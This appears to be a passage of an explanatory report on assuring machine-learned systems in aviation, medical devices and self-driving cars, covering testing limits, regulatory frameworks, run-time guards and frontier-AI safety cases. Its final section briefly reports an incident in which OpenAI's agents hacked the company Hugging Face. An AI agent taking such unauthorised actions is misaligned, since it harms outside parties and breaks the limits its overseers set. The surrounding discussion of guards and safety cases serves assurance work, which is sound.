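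Testing on similar examples will not reveal the mistake. Suppose the network misses the runway in 0.1% of daytime images and 5% of night images, and 2% of the test images show night landings. The testers will measure a miss rate of about 0.2%. An airline that makes half its landings at night will have a miss rate of 2.55%, about thirteen times as high. The testers measured correctly, but there was epistemic doubt about their assumption that the test images resembled the airline's flights.

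The logic doubt comes from the weights. The code that runs a network mostly multiplies, adds and compares, and a programmer can trace and test it like any other code. But as with the F-15 network, running every line reveals very little. A reviewer cannot say which requirement one weight among millions serves, or what would go wrong if it were slightly larger. In *Accountable partial understanding*, a paper on the security of AI agents, Dykstra (2026) writes that people must characterise the behaviour of such systems because they cannot reconstruct it from the program's logic.

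Developers therefore rely heavily on tests, which have the limits that Butler and Finelli described. If a network processes n independent, representative inputs without an error, a tester can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. For example, 30,000 such images without an error support a claim that the error rate is below about one in 10,000.

Solvers can prove some properties of small networks. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, originally looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes. Researchers trained 45 networks to reproduce the table in under three megabytes. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues checked these networks with a solver. Each network has only 300 internal units, and each unit either passes on its input or outputs zero. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive units, the network is a linear formula, so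 the solver can search the patterns and rule out whole groups of them at once. It proved, for example, that one network always advises a strong right turn when an intruder is close and approaching from the left. It also found a network that broke one of the required properties.

ACAS Xu suited proof because each network has five inputs with a clear physical meaning, and the original table gives a correct answer for every situation. A runway detector lacks both a small set of physically meaningful inputs and a table of correct answers to check against.

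### What the aviation authorities have put in writing

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes learned systems, which finish training before they enter service, from learning systems, which keep changing in operation and are therefore adaptive. The FAA wants to approach the two differently. Engineers can test and approve a particular version of a learned system, much as they do with other software, but assurance of a learning system would have to continue for as long as the system learned. The FAA also intends to begin with lower-risk uses and build on that experience.

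The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grades AI systems by their relation to people. Level 1 AI assists a person, Level 2 AI cooperates or collaborates with one, and Level 3 is advanced automation. SAE and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the aviation industry, have worked on a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, since 2019.

| Document | What it covers | What it excludes or defers | Standing |
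|---|---|---|---|
| FAA roadmap, 2024 | The difference between learned and learning systems | Detailed requirements for either | A plan |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02, 2024 | Levels 1 and 2, with the model frozen at approval | Learning in service, reinforcement learning, Level 3 | Guidance |
| EASA's first rulemaking proposal, NPA 2025-07 | Levels 1 and 2, supervised and unsupervised learning | Reinforcement learning, knowledge-based, hybrid and generative AI | Awaiting EASA's responses to comments in September 2026 |
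| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, June 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 | Depends on the final text | Draft guidance |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Supervised learning completed before deployment | Other kinds of learning, left to later issues | Still a draft in 2025 |

In supervised learning, a program learns from examples that come with correct answers, while in unsupervised learning it looks for patterns in examples that have none. Unmanned Airspace reports that EASA intends to extend its framework later to the techniques that the 2025 proposal leaves out.

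EASA's decision to begin with frozen models reflects its own step-by-step approach to assurance. European law does not require it to exclude learning in service. EASA wrote the proposal in response to the section of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act on requirements for high-risk systems. Article 15, in that section, expressly provides for systems that continue to learn and requires their developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs.

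For a frozen model, EASA's guidance replaces some of the missing review with controls on data. Developers state the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system may operate, and show that their data cover it. They keep separate data for testing and verify the model after training, then again on the aircraft's hardware, since rounding or compression may have changed its outputs. These steps address epistemic doubt about the examples more than logic doubt about the weights. Developers can check coverage only for conditions they have recognised as relevant, such as landing at night.

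The draft of ARP6983/ED-324 connects this work to the older rules. Machine-learning specialists write a precise description of the trained model, and software engineers implement it under DO-178C. Every line of code then traces back to a requirement, as DO-178C requires. But that requirement is largely the list of weights, and nobody can trace an individual weight back to the need to find a runway. The older rules therefore work well for verifying the implementation, but the new rules have to cover the harder stage of developing the model.

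AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* lists the additions in the June 2026 draft, and learning in service is not among them. A rule that admits reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, may still exclude an adaptive controller, because developers can do all the training in a simulator and freeze the result. According to AVweb, a second rulemaking proposal, still to come, will apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation.

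Freezing a network before deployment delays improvements. Suppose airports begin to install a new type of runway light that the network misinterprets, and aircraft encounter it on one landing in 1,000. If retraining, testing and approval take a year, a fleet that makes 200,000 landings a year will encounter the lights about 200 times before the update arrives. A network that learned in service might adjust sooner, but it might also draw a wrong inference from the first few landings and apply it to ordinary runways.

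### Approving later changes in advance

The FDA has found a compromise for medical devices. In a 2019 discussion paper, it observed that the AI devices it had authorised typically had "locked" algorithms, and proposed letting manufacturers describe future changes in their original application. Congress gave it explicit authority to do this in December 2022. A manufacturer with an authorised *predetermined change control plan* can make changes that follow the plan without a new application.

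Under the FDA's guidance of December 2024, a plan has three parts. The first describes the permitted changes. The second sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release an update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how one change may affect another. The manufacturer must also say whether people or software will carry out the updates, and whether all devices will get the same ones.

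The first device authorised with such a plan was Caption Guidance, in February 2020. It guides a nurse or doctor who is not an ultrasound specialist in moving the probe to get usable images of the heart. The FDA's 2019 paper shows how a plan works with a hypothetical alarm for intensive care. The alarm uses a patient's electrocardiogram, blood pressure and blood-oxygen signals to detect the onset of instability:

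1. **Permitted change:** the manufacturer may retrain the algorithm on new data from the same kinds of signal, to reduce false alarms or correct poor performance in some groups of patients.
2. **Tests:** it must follow the agreed methods for handling data, retraining and evaluation, and show that the new version detects instability at least as well.
3. **Limits:** the alarm must keep its original purpose. If retraining also enabled it to predict instability 15 minutes ahead, the manufacturer could not advertise or release that function under the plan. It would need a new review.

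The strength of such a plan depends on how the manufacturer writes the tests. Suppose the plan requires 95% confidence that the alarm detects at least 90% of unstable patients. A new version that detects 282 of 300 passes, because the lower limit of the usual 95% confidence interval is about 91%. A version that detects 94 of 100 has the same detection rate but fails, because the lower limit is below 88%.

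It also matters which earlier version an update is compared with. If a rule allows each version to be one percentage point worse than the one before it, ten updates could lower the detection rate from 94% to 84% without breaking the rule. Comparing every version with the original would prevent this.

A change control plan reduces epistemic doubt by allowing a device to be updated with data about the patients it serves. It adds logic doubt about the procedure, because the authority has to decide beforehand that the procedure's tests would catch a dangerous version. That is much easier than proving in advance that every version will be safe. Each new version stays fixed while the manufacturer tests it, and a version that fails is not released to hospitals.

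Aviation already has a limited equivalent in Europe, where an approved design organisation may itself approve minor changes to an aircraft. Retraining a network in a way that changed how an aircraft responded to danger would probably count as a major change, but an authority could in principle define in advance which retraining was minor.

The FDA has also accepted some adaptation during use. In May 2023 it cleared the controller of the iLet, a wearable insulin pump. To start it, the user enters only a body weight, and the controller then keeps adjusting the doses to that person's glucose readings. In a 13-week trial with 326 participants, the share of haemoglobin with glucose attached, a measure of average blood sugar, fell from 7.9% to 7.3% among iLet users and stayed at 7.7% in the group receiving standard care.

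This controller could get clearance when adaptive flight controls could not because an insulin pump needs its adaptation every day, so a trial of ordinary length can measure the benefit. Glucose also changes over minutes, so a user who gets a warning can eat sugar or disconnect the pump. Rare harm was still hard to measure. Severe low-glucose episodes occurred at a rate of 17.7 per 100 participant-years with the iLet and 10.8 with standard care, but there were too few to show whether the difference was real.

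### Guarding a learned part or trusting it

Rules about data and retraining try to assure the learned part itself, an approach that Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) call the "trustworthy" perspective in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They argue, as Rushby had in 2016, that engineers cannot understand learned components as completely as classical assurance requires. They therefore prefer a "dependability" perspective, which minimizes the trust needed in the learned part by surrounding it with simpler guards, much like the run-time monitors described earlier.

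The dependability perspective works well for a geofence, which keeps a drone inside a permitted area. The guard needs the drone's position, its speed and a map of the boundary. If the drone flies at 15 m/s and can slow down at 5 m/s², it needs 22.5 metres to stop. With a position error of up to 5 metres, the guard must start slowing it at least 27.5 metres from the boundary. A neural network could choose the route without affecting the safety argument, because the guard gets all its information from satellite positioning and the map.

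A guard for a self-driving car needs the positions of pedestrians. The proof for the braking filter assumed the distance to an obstacle was correct, but in traffic that distance usually comes from a learned perception system. If the distance is wrong, even a verified guard can fail to prevent a collision. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* that a system needs an accurate model of its world to act safely, but that on the dependability view nobody can assure the accuracy of a model built by learned perception.

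In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then about 110 metres away, travelling at about 44 miles per hour, and could have stopped in about 30 metres. But the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. The software's designers had not provided for pedestrians away from a crossing.

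The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking was a simpler safeguard that might have saved her, but Uber's engineers had set it to switch off whenever their computer was driving. Volvo later simulated the approach with that system active, and the car avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. Uber's engineers had also programmed a one-second delay before hard braking because they worried about false alarms. A safeguard that brakes for any object ahead needs less perception, but it will also brake for a drifting plastic bag, and the driver behind may not stop in time.

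Both approaches have limits, so Bloomfield and Rushby treat them as the ends of a spectrum. Where a guard must use learned perception, they look for ways to depend on it less. One is diversity, or using perception systems that differ from one another. Another is to divide the operating conditions into small sets, which they call micro-ODDs, so that engineers can judge the perception system separately in each.

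As with separately written programs, diversity gives less protection than the separate error rates suggest. Suppose a camera system misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and a laser system misses one in 100. If the misses were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian once in 100,000 encounters. But suppose a tenth of encounters happen in fog, where the systems miss 0.91% and 9.1% of pedestrians, while in clear air they miss only 0.01% and 0.1%. Each system's overall error rate is unchanged, but both now miss the same pedestrian about once in 12,000 encounters. Littlewood and Rushby's alternative, multiplying by the probability that the second channel has any fault at all, does not solve this, because nobody could plausibly claim that a learned detector is perfect. A micro-ODD that excludes fog does help. If the car can tell when there is fog and refuses to drive in it, both systems will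 miss the same pedestrian only about once in ten million encounters.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, say that attention tends to move from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", which they consider backwards. Their advice suits a machine with one dangerous function, because engineers can specify what the guard must prevent. It is harder to follow when the same model writes software, answers medical questions and operates other programs.

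### Safety cases for general-purpose AI

Barrett and colleagues point out that DO-178C specifies how much assurance a given risk requires, but that no such standard exists for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, so its developers must decide for themselves. They may have more confidence in a limited claim, such as a maximum probability of serious damage, than in a claim of no risk.

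Changes in a system or its surroundings can undermine either claim. Dykstra wants developers of AI agents, which choose their own steps and tools, to state their assumptions, record what they do not understand, and keep both up to date. Dykstra also proposes measuring "invalidation latency", roughly how long people keep relying on a conclusion after an assumption behind it has failed. Dykstra argues from examples, including an update to an insulin-delivery system, and does not test the idea in operation.

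OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, applies the idea before training has finished. The company wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Freezing a model before release cannot prevent harm during training, and OpenAI was responding partly to a July incident in which its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning training, not deployment. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance to the next stage.
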